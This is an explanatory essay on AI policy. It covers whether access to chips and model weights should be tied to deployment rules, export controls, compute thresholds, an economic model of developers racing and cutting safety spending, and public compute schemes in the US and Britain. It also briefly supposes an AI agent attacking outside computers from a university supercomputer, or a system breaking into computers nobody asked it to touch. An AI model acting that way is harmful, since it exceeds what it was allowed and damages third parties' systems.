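# Separating access to compute and model weights from rules on how AI systems are deployed

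## Where AI rules can attach: inputs, developers, models and uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use these chips to train a model and produce its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Governments influence the supply of compute and weights. They subsidise chips for universities and start-ups, they license or forbid chip exports, and the United States has written but never enforced an export control on weights. Governments also regulate finished AI systems, setting out what a developer must do before releasing one and what a bank or an employer may do with it afterwards.

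A government can tie access to chips and model weights to rules on how AI systems are deployed, or it can keep the two separate. If it ties them, a developer gets chips or weights only by accepting duties about safety or conduct, which gives the government leverage over firms that need these inputs. If it keeps them separate, it supplies or restricts chips and weights for reasons specific to those inputs, and leaves duties on released systems to other laws. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can still find the chips or the model when the duty falls due.

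### From the chip to the user

A company building a general-purpose chatbot uses chips that were designed, very likely by Nvidia, then made in a factory and installed in a data centre. A government can intervene when the chips are sold, by requiring an export licence, or earlier, by controlling the machines that make them.

The company probably rents its chips. Most AI development happens on chips that developers access remotely through cloud providers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. A rule can therefore attach to the provider as well. The usual example is a know-your-customer check, which requires the provider to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and sometimes what the customer intends to do.

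The developer then trains the model and adjusts it in cheaper rounds afterwards. At this stage, lawmakers have mostly relied on a training-compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a model's developer has extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds, 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, and 20,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 58 days. The American order required companies above its threshold to notify the government of the training run and share the results of safety tests. The European act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold presents systemic risk.

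After training, the company has a file of weights. It can keep the file on its own servers and sell the model's answers, or it can publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open weights". Rules at this point concern how well the company must guard the file and to whom it may send it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put certain weights on the US export control list. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry for weights.

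A deployment obligation is a duty that begins when a developer releases or sells an AI system, or when somebody puts it to use. If a bank uses a chatbot to sort loan applications, a use-based rule applies because of what the bank is doing, regardless of which model or chips the chatbot runs on. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required developers, distributors and larger business users of AI in fields such as banking and employment to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

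Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based rules for the most advanced systems because they think firms change more slowly than models or uses do. Whether such a rule applies depends on a feature of the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research into broadly capable AI. An entity-based rule covers the company at every stage of the sequence above, including its handling of trade secrets and its private use of a model it never releases.

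Unlike all these duties, an access rule determines who may obtain compute or weights, and on what terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds set duties for developers as capability rises but barely address who downstream may obtain the capability.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

According to Sastry and colleagues, compute appeals to governments because of four properties. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. One that Amazon announced, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. Compute is excludable because a chip's owner can disconnect an unwelcome user, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to others. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, few firms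 make the chips. By the survey's figures, which date from roughly 2020 to 2023, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip). The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricated the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to halt AI development, says the supply remains very concentrated.

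Officials can miss a data centre if its owner puts it underground or inside another industrial site. Even when they find one, they need the operator's cooperation to learn what runs in it, because most data centres mix AI with other work.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high only on concentration. The medium rating makes sense for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, because it can refuse a customer as easily as a cloud provider can. But it loses that power once a copy gets out. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. A government that claims to have deleted every copy also has no good way to prove it to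 another government.

Controlling chips is an effective way to regulate training and services with millions of users, but it is much less effective against a single person running downloaded weights. Running models takes up most AI compute (Amazon's cloud division once put the share at 90% of its own AI workload), but that total is spread across many users who each need little.

Sastry and colleagues use this asymmetry to argue for acting early. They say deployment rules cannot be enough for the most severe risks, because regulators will miss many copies of a model, especially stolen copies held by criminals or hostile states. Some harms also don't depend on the scale of deployment, since one user who obtains the design of a new pathogen can pass it on to thousands. They conclude that governments should add rules on development to rules on deployment, and that controlling compute is the most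 practical way to regulate development. This is a good argument for monitoring large training runs, but it doesn't by itself show that a government should make access to chips conditional on promises about later products, since a reporting duty would also make the runs visible.

### What a compute threshold misses

Compute is easy to measure in hardware but harder to measure in a finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan note, for example, that it is unclear whether the total includes the compute used to produce synthetic training data, or whether repeated operations count twice when a run fails and engineers restart it from a saved point. A legislature can answer such questions, but two legislatures may answer them differently, and a developer near a compute threshold has an incentive to choose the convenient reading.

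The larger problem is that the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, around the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a second threshold of $100 million in training cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered this small model, although it beat many much larger ones at coding and mathematics, partly by using more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues more generally that techniques applied while a model is running can improve its abilities without any more training compute, so a count of training operations misses these gains.

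The compute needed to train a model of a given ability also keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it drops by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, one of equal ability would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of that range, or in about seven months at the high end. A regulator could manage the slower rate but could hardly manage the faster one.

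*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that the same improvements usually help developers with large clusters too, so the most capable models will still come from those with the most compute, and a government need only keep up with the frontier as it moves. This seems right if the worry is a rival pulling ahead. It is less comforting if the worry is a fixed level of ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, which more people can afford every year no matter who leads.

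Developers may also learn to train across many small sites. *International Security Applications* doubts that training over large numbers of home computers will ever be feasible, while *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open how far methods that need little communication between sites can keep pace with big data centres. For now, a compute threshold is a tolerable way to decide whom to look at first. *The California Report* similarly treats thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

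### Three ways to attach conditions

In a decoupled design, receiving compute or weights brings no deployment obligation. For example, a public cluster might grant a university group computing time based on the merit of its project and leave general law to govern anything the group later sells. A chatbot the group releases may still face strict duties, but the same duties would apply if the group had bought its own chips.

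Conditional access means supplying compute or model weights only to those who meet stated requirements. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, lets American exporters seek a licence to sell certain AI chips to China if they first certify a list of facts about supply, security and testing (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) goes further and proposes making the newest chips available only to participants in a scheme that oversees large training runs.

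Continuing conditions govern how the recipient later uses what it received. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, a foreign data centre that already has covered chips needs a licence if it later starts supplying large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. (Following an executive order, the text uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules have "artificial intelligence".) The licence requirement is legally possible because the chips stay subject to US export law after the sale. A change of use can therefore require a new licence even if, as Morrison Foerster note, the present holder had no part in the original transaction.

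The last two designs overlap somewhat. Under one of the terms for sales to China published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the exporter certifies that the recipient "will employ" rigorous customer checks against unauthorised remote use. The exporter certifies this once, before shipment, but the promise covers what the recipient does afterwards, so its value depends on whether someone can later check that the recipient is keeping it.

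### Security conditions and safety conditions

Conditions also differ in what they protect against. Security conditions aim to stop people from stealing or diverting the input, for example by guarding data centres, protecting weights from hackers and checking who owns a customer. Safety conditions concern how the resulting system behaves, such as whether it helps a stranger make a nerve agent or breaks into computers that nobody asked it to touch. A company can meet one kind and fail the other. It may secure a dangerous model well, or build a harmless one and lose it to thieves, who can then retrain it.

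American chip rules are almost entirely about security. The terms for sales to China include screening of remote users, independent testing of the chips' performance, and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Under the November 2026 rule, whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters and how much compute it gets. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter should keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers' ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it fears what AI could do for foreign armies and spies, but the rules don't require anyone to test a model.

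On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an AI accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord includes internal controls to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, as well as audits and outside evaluations. These safety commitments are voluntary, and no company's supply of chips depends on them.

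This division exists because a chip seller can investigate the buyer's ownership at the time of sale but cannot test a model that the buyer has not yet trained. A safety condition on compute must therefore be either a requirement about how the developer works or a promise about the future. A supplier of weights can test the model before handing it over, but the recipient can change it afterwards, possibly on a machine that no one else knows about.

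Five questions help identify these differences in any actual scheme: what the supplier provides; what the recipient must do in return; when the condition lapses (at delivery, at the end of a grant, on release of a model, or never); who can check compliance, and with what evidence; and what happened once the scheme was running, if it ever ran. The AI Diffusion Rule covered the first four in detail, but there is almost no evidence on the fifth because the rule was not enforced.

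## Cheaper compute and safety in an economic model of competing developers

A government that makes compute cheaper for AI developers affects how much they spend on safety, even if it attaches no conditions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this effect mathematically. In the model, developers race to build an advanced AI system and divide their compute between making it more capable and making it safer. Nobody has measured most of the model's parameters, so it can't predict what a particular subsidy would do, but it is useful for working out what the effect depends on. Overall, it gives little support to unconditional subsidies and rather more to subsidies that depend on safety.

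### The players and their choices

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It chooses an amount Xₚ to spend on performance and an amount Xₛ to spend on safety, and all the developers choose at the same time. Performance p and safety s then follow from two formulas:

p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α / p^θ

B and A measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how well the work scales, so 1% more performance compute raises performance by about β%, and 1% more safety compute raises safety by about α%. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety a developer gets from the same safety compute. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

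Jensen and colleagues chose these power laws because experiments have found that neural network performance grows with compute in roughly this way. They acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety scales, although results on some safety benchmarks follow a similar pattern.

A developer's safety, s, is its odds of not causing a disaster. If s = 9, the odds are nine to one, or a 90% chance of not causing one. In general this chance is s/(1 + s). In the basic version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance that nobody does, σ, is the product of the individual chances. Two developers at 90% give σ = 81%. In a second version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

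A developer's chance q of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The prize is worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer pays a cost d, which may differ between them. A developer's expected payoff u in the basic version is therefore:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

The first term is the chance of a safe outcome times the chance of winning, the second is the expected cost of a disaster, and the third is spending on compute.

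Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. They couldn't solve the equations in closed form, so they wrote a program that calculates each developer's best reply to the others and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They used the same program to test each of their general claims at many combinations of parameters, and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. This is good evidence about the model but not a mathematical proof.

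The developers buy too little safety even by their own standards, because each pays the full cost of its safety work while everyone shares the benefit. Jensen gives a simple example in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a post in a series on the model. Two firms each earn 1 if both act safely. A risky action triples a firm's payoff but adds a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If one firm takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and the other expects 0.5. If both do, each expects 0.75. Each firm does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both acted safely.

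### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Substituting the first formula into the second gives safety in terms of compute alone:

s = (A / B^θ) · Xₛ^α / Xₚ^(θβ)

If a developer responds to a price cut by multiplying both kinds of compute by the same factor c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Safety rises if α is larger than θβ and falls if α is smaller, because in the second case the extra performance lowers safety by more than the extra safety work raises it.

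For example, if α and β are both 0.5, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. When a developer doubles its compute for both, its safety odds rise by about 19% if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall by about 29% if θ is 2.

A developer could avoid the loss by increasing its safety compute faster than its performance compute. It has little reason to, since performance wins it the prize while its rivals enjoy the safety for free. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. A lower price reduces safety under the same condition. (The introduction to their paper words the condition differently, but the equations support this version.)

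The case for cheap compute as a safety measure therefore depends on θ, whose value nobody knows. Jensen and colleagues cite one hopeful experiment, in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew. But AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so ordinary progress can be mistaken for progress in safety. Such scores could make α look larger than it is.

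### Discounts for one developer

A government can also offer different prices to different developers. Cloud companies already do this through partnerships with AI firms, and an export control has a similar effect because it makes chips more expensive for developers in one country. Jensen and colleagues find that if disasters harm the developers enough, a large enough discount for a single developer can bring the chance of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The developer's rivals can barely compete, so it no longer needs to hurry and can spend its cheap compute on safety.

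This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that valued a more powerful system for its own sake would keep pushing performance after its rivals had dropped out. The discount also has to be very large. In the paper's simulations, unless θ is low, cutting one developer's price reduces safety at first and improves it only when the price is much lower. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the paper, Jensen notes that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the developers who are behind may trade safety for performance to catch up.

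With a smaller discount, the best choice of recipient depends partly on θ. Suppose one developer is better at turning compute into performance. When θ is high, helping this leader is better for safety than helping the laggard, because it eases the pressure on the leader, whereas helping the laggard makes the race closer. In a simulation where the leader was twice as productive and the discount was half the price, helping only the leader was the best policy for fairly high values of θ, and subsidising nobody was best for still higher values. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better.

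Helping the more cautious developer does not reliably improve safety, and the effect depends on what "cautious" means. Suppose a cautious developer is one that believes safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping that developer is then the better choice if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but helping the rival may be safer if the rival is only somewhat more optimistic.

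If a cautious developer is instead one that expects to lose more in a disaster (a higher d), helping it is often the worse choice. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen ran the model with θ at 0.5 and at 1.5, on either side of the point where price changes reverse their effect. In both cases, if one firm had to pay more for compute, the outcome was safer when it was the cautious firm. A reckless firm that falls behind cuts corners on safety much more than a cautious one does. Jensen suspects that the result depends on the assumption that a firm can cause a disaster without winning. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the leader can cause a disaster, and a firm that knows it can't lead drops out.

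### A worked example with two firms

The following example is an illustration. Its parameters are invented, and the results come from solving the model's equations for them.

This example sets α and β to 0.5, θ to 2, and A, B and the price r to 1. Performance is the square root of performance compute, and the safety odds are the square root of safety compute, divided by performance compute. Any firm can cause a disaster. If one happens, the bold firm loses only its chance of the prize (d = 0), while the cautious firm also expects to lose an amount equal to the prize (d = 1). Every subsidy halves the price of the compute it covers.

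| Policy | Chance that the bold firm causes no disaster | Chance that the cautious firm causes no disaster | Overall risk of disaster | Public cost, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 85.7% | 92.8% | 20.5% | 0 |
| Half price for both firms | 84.7% | 92.5% | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Half price for the cautious firm | 84.7% | 92.5% | 21.6% | 5.5% |
| Half price for the bold firm | 85.9% | 92.9% | 20.3% | 5.7% |
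| Half price on safety compute only | 86.8% | 93.2% | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Half price for firms that meet a 93.75% safety target | 93.75% | 93.75% | 12.1% | 12.0% |

The uniform subsidy nearly doubles the compute the firms buy and makes the world slightly more dangerous. The condition on θ predicts this, since θ is above α/β.

Helping only the cautious firm does almost as much harm as helping both. The cautious firm's chance of winning rises from 42% to 46%, so the bold firm has less to lose in a disaster and, because the race is closer, more to gain from extra performance. The cautious firm also becomes slightly less safe as it speeds up. Helping only the bold firm reduces the risk a little, because a firm with a large lead has more to lose in a disaster. This reduction is far too small to justify subsidising reckless firms, and different parameters could reverse it.

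The subsidy with a safety target costs about as much as the uniform one and cuts the risk by roughly two fifths. Both firms accept it, but the bold firm only narrowly, since its payoff is 0.379 if it meets the target and 0.375 if it turns down the discount and pays full price. It would have preferred no scheme at all, which would have given it a payoff of 0.400 and a lead over its rival.

The risk depends on where the government sets the target. If the government raises it to 95%, the bold firm opts out, only the cautious firm qualifies, and the risk is 18.6%. If the government sets it at 80%, both firms already pass, so the scheme amounts to a uniform subsidy with added paperwork, and the risk is 21.7%. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines a related problem by modeling a minimum safety requirement on a general-purpose developer and the specialists who build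 on its technology.

### Paying for safety instead of compute

Jensen returns to these policies in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu. It compares discounts on inputs to safety research, subsidies for developers certified to meet a safety threshold, and penalties for developers that fail to meet one. Jensen finds that all three promote safety better than compute subsidies that developers can use as they like. Subsidies for certified developers and penalties can be significantly more effective and cost-effective than discounts on safety inputs.

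Discounting safety inputs is a weaker option partly because developers can spend the savings on speed. In the model, a discount on safety compute has the same effect as an increase in A, the productivity of safety work. Jensen's earlier simulations in *Safety and performance with competing managers* showed that a higher A raises both safety and performance. In the worked example, the bold firm buys 24% more performance compute when its safety compute is half price, and the cautious firm buys 31% more. A supplier would also have to verify whether developers were using the chips for safety or performance work, which is hard because both can run on the same chips.

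Under certification, an auditor examines a developer's spending plans. If the plans meet the safety threshold, the developer gets a discount on everything it buys, including compute to improve performance. It can spend the money however it likes as long as it meets the threshold.

Certifying firms for a compute subsidy works differently from choosing a safe developer and giving it money. A government that picks a safe-looking firm relies on how the firm behaves before it has the subsidy, but the subsidy then changes the behaviour of both the firm and its rivals. In the worked example, the government would correctly identify the cautious firm as safer, give it cheap compute, and end up with both firms less safe than before. Certification depends on how safe the firm will be once it has the subsidy. A firm that would use the discount to race ahead fails, however good its record, and a firm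 with a poor record can qualify by changing its plans. A certified firm's rival can get the same discount on the same terms, so the rival has a way to keep up other than reducing safety.

An auditor who approves a plan must also make sure the developer follows it. Otherwise the developer could use the cheap compute to improve performance and drop the safety work. A government could pay in instalments or demand the money back if the developer breaks the plan. It could also pay only for finished results. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the EU promise payments for specific breakthroughs in making generative AI safe. Paying afterwards removes the need to trust a plan, but a small laboratory may need the compute before it can achieve anything.

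Penalties avoid the public cost. Jensen argues that developers might even welcome them, because each could then be safe without fearing that a rival will defect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a provider selling access to a language model, finds a similar trade-off. Audits and fines raise safety investment without extra public funds but cut the profits from adopting AI, while subsidies raise both but require public money. Penalties also apply to firms that don't want the government's compute. But fining every unsafe developer, whoever supplied its chips, is ordinary regulation rather than a condition on access to compute.

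### What the regulator would need to know and control

Certification requires someone to measure safety. In the model, s is the odds against a disaster, which no test produces. An auditor could use indicators that are easier to observe, such as staff numbers or benchmark scores, and developers would then have a reason to improve those. If benchmark scores mostly follow capability, as AI Frontiers reports, a subsidy based on them could reward developers for racing on performance, which it was meant to discourage.

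The auditors have incentives too. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses state proposals for private certifiers of AI companies, including a Connecticut pilot with up to five certifiers. Developers would typically choose and pay their own certifier, so certifiers may be reluctant to fail them. A compute subsidy would make this worse because a certificate would immediately be worth money. The government could hire the auditors itself, but it may still have to encourage them to develop better methods. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) studies this problem using evolutionary game theory.

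In the model, the government also controls the price of all the compute a developer buys, whereas real developers can go to other suppliers. A public programme that provides 1% of a firm's compute at half price saves the firm 0.5% of its compute bill, and few firms would accept an expensive safety target for that. A university group with no other source of chips might accept almost any target, but it is probably not one of the developers racing for the prize. So public subsidies give a government the most leverage over the developers who least need restraining. Export controls may reach larger firms, as long as those firms have no good substitute for the controlled chips. Charging firms different prices creates a further problem, because a firm with a discount could resell its compute to one without.

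Finally, Jensen and colleagues assume complete information. The government and all the developers know each developer's productivity, beliefs about safety and expected loss from a disaster. Without this knowledge, the government can't tell which firm to subsidise, since a small change in beliefs can reverse which one it should choose. Firms would also have an incentive to present themselves as whichever type gets the subsidy. Certification needs less of this information because the same target applies to everyone, but a government that doesn't know what firms will accept can still easily set the target too low, or too high, as with the 95% target that the bold firm refused.

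### Later models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the risk of catastrophe can rise or fall, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. An article on the paper (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026) explains that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, while with many firms, competition absorbs the extra resources. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheap compute depends on technology, through θ, and this paper makes it depend on market structure as well. A government planning a general subsidy would have to guess both the technology and the market structure.

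*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how a safety requirement can lead laboratories to do more capability research. Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to use for that research. In the baseline, they choose 50%, use 5% for safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a rule makes every laboratory use 25% for safety, they raise their research share to 75% by taking compute from customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. If they also follow a common rule on the pace of research, the risk falls to 4.1%. If safety research becomes more productive instead, the laboratories race faster, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

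Gan's probabilities are illustrative, and the size of the effect depends heavily on them. But the same mechanism weakens Jensen's discounts on safety inputs, which suggests that a government should set a target for the safety of the whole system rather than for the compute spent on safety. A developer required to spend a quarter of its compute on safety can still race with the rest. Racing while meeting a whole-system target is harder, because in Jensen's model with a positive θ, every gain in performance makes the target more expensive to reach. However, nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of the whole system, whereas an auditor can at least hope to count the compute spent on safety.

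## Public compute for researchers and start-ups in the United States, Britain and India

Public compute goes mostly to university researchers and small companies, over whom a government has more leverage than over the racing firms in Jensen and colleagues' model. California plans a public cluster and the European Union already runs public supercomputers. The three national schemes below differ in how they distribute compute. The British and Indian terms deal mainly with who the applicant is and what the project is for, and leave regulation of the finished model largely to other laws.

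### The American pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR draws on many suppliers instead of one national machine. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* describes NAIRR's intended users as researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions that lack the infrastructure of large technology companies.

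NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in the pilot since 2024. By September 2026 the pilot had passed 800 projects and had more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will now run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it that status.

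NSF doesn't expect to compete with the largest AI companies. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said at a public session that the agency will be "priced out" of the highest level of computing. She wants broad access to computing one level down, close enough to the top that researchers can test an idea and then take it to a larger machine.

### GovAI's proposal: more compute, more review

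Before the pilot began, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) advised the task force designing NAIRR that larger allocations should receive closer scrutiny. Heim and Anderljung both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation in Oxford.

Under the proposal, a researcher with a small allocation would describe the planned work and sign a code of conduct. NAIRR would spot-check whether the researcher was using the chips for that work. A project with a large allocation would have to follow the AI risk framework that the US standards agency was then writing, pass an extended review, and accept policies on how its model could be published and used. NAIRR could also require outside audits or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

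Heim and Anderljung chose compute as the trigger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models have more uses, both good and bad. They thought looking only at a project's intended use would miss too much, since a drug-discovery tool can also design toxic substances. They suggested a boundary between tiers at a fraction of the compute used to train the best current systems. The boundary would vary by field, because a leading protein-folding model takes far less compute to train than a leading language model.

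If the top tier's boundary is tied to the best systems, and those systems improve faster than NSF's compute allocations grow, fewer projects will reach the tier each year, even though the models they can train keep improving. A fixed boundary would cover more of these projects but would eventually put routine academic work under extended review.

Heim and Anderljung also proposed that NAIRR host the models researchers built with its compute and let other people use them through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to a model without handing over its weights. NAIRR could filter the requests, watch for suspicious use, and make researchers apply separately for models with a high potential for misuse. NAIRR would keep this control as long as the weights stayed on the server. But somebody would have to pay for the server, and outside scientists could run only the experiments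 the interface allowed.

How far NSF took up either idea is unclear. Britain's scheme has something close to the tiers, at least at the application stage.

### Getting time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, is part of Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR). The public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) allocates AIRR's computing time together with a government department. The smallest awards come through the Gateway route. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, updated in October 2026, each successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU hours to use within three months on Isambard-AI or on Zenith, a machine at Cambridge. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Applicants may come from universities, companies or other organisations based in Britain.

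The computing time is free, but a company must put its own money into the project. In a feasibility study, the donated compute can make up at most 70% of a small firm's eligible project costs, so a firm that receives compute worth £7,000 must have at least £3,000 of other eligible costs. For a large company doing experimental development, the limit is 25%. These limits come from British subsidy law and are unrelated to safety.

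A member of the delivery team gives each Gateway application what UKRI calls a "light touch review". The reviewer asks whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and who will benefit, and how it supports government priorities. Bias and data privacy are listed as possible research topics, but an applicant doesn't have to discuss the project's ethics to score well. If too many good applications arrive, UKRI allocates some of the computing time by partial lottery.

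Larger awards get more scrutiny. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months, and its four assessment criteria include ethical or responsible-research considerations and how the applicant will manage them. Applicants review up to five of each other's proposals, and those who don't return their reviews on time lose their own chance of an award. UKRI puts applicants into separate pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. These reviewers can probably judge whether a proposal is good science, but they are less likely to know whether a biology model could help someone make a pathogen.

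UKRI expects applicants for a middle tier of compute to have already used a smaller award. This mainly tests technical readiness, but it also gives UKRI a record of how a team behaved with a few chips before giving it access to more.

Even the largest of these awards is small by the standards of frontier AI. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1.4 million GPU hours come to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or half the training threshold in the EU's AI Act. Real training runs are slower, so the usable figure is lower. A Gateway award gives less than 1% of the threshold. The whole of Isambard-AI could pass it in about three weeks at full speed, so the limits on individual awards contribute a good deal to safety, though nobody seems to have designed them for that purpose.

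### What a user of Isambard-AI agrees to

Every user must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a contract between Bristol and the user's institution. The institution is responsible for everything its users do on the machine and must cover Bristol against claims from third parties.

Users may run only the project they described when they applied. They may not use the machine for anything illegal, or for any of a long list of "immoral" purposes that includes fraud, terrorism and pornography. They must have permission for the datasets they use, follow data protection law, and exchange data only with locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved. They must also comply with British and American export controls, for both the project's results and the people who get access.

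Bristol's terms on AI require users to comply, where relevant, with the EU's AI Act, any British laws on AI, and the guidance issued under them. A separate clause requires users to run any AI in accordance with government guidance as well as law, which can turn voluntary guidance into a contractual duty. For example, if the British government advised researchers to test certain models for dangerous abilities before running them at scale, Bristol could enforce the advice without changing its contract. However, Bristol leaves compliance to users and accepts no responsibility for checking it.

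The ethics clause is in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the terms of Bristol's own grant for Isambard-AI. It makes Bristol and the funder jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues "relating to the Project" and getting any approval needed before work starts. Another clause lets the funder ask for information about the Project's outputs for up to seven years after the grant ends. The schedule defines "the Project" as buying, running and managing access to Isambard-AI, and expressly excludes users' research, so neither clause applies to users' models.

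Bristol has strong powers while a project is running. It can ask for information about a user's data and results to check compliance, and pass details to UKRI or the government. It can suspend access if it or UKRI thinks a user is breaking the terms, and halt a program to protect the machine or other people's work. It can also close an account if the user's activity is a security risk to any third party, which would presumably cover an AI agent that attacked outside computers from Bristol.

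But the machine's operator doesn't choose the projects. *Applying for Access*, from Bristol's supercomputing centre (BriCS), explains that outside bodies allocate the time and that the centre is not allowed to extend a project. So the funder reads the plan, while the operator is better placed to see what is running. A spot check of the kind Heim and Anderljung proposed would need both the funder and the operator.

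### After the model leaves Bristol

Several of Bristol's terms still apply to results after the computing is finished. Users own the intellectual property they generate but must make every reasonable effort to use it in line with Isambard-AI's purpose. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* describes that purpose as research that informs "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", along with research by universities, nonprofits and public bodies, so almost any academic project would qualify. Users must also share useful results with the public and may not do the research for private or commercial gain.

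Neither the Access Terms nor these schedules require anyone to test a model before releasing it, restrict who may download it, or report harm it later causes. A user who trains a risky model on Isambard-AI and publishes the weights could therefore comply with every clause about results, as long as no export control or other law forbids publication. The duty to share results slightly favours publishing the weights, although a researcher could argue that a paper about the model is enough. Heim and Anderljung suggested hosting models for cases like this, where academics want to share their work but the weights might be dangerous in the wrong hands.

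Bristol's strongest sanction, closing an account, also has no effect on a team that has finished its project and copied its weights elsewhere. Bristol could sue for losses caused by a breach, including damage to its reputation, but it would first have to identify a clause the team had broken. It could add a clause on model releases at any time by posting new terms on its website. Anyone who kept using the machine would be accepting those terms, but a former user would have a good argument for not being bound by them.

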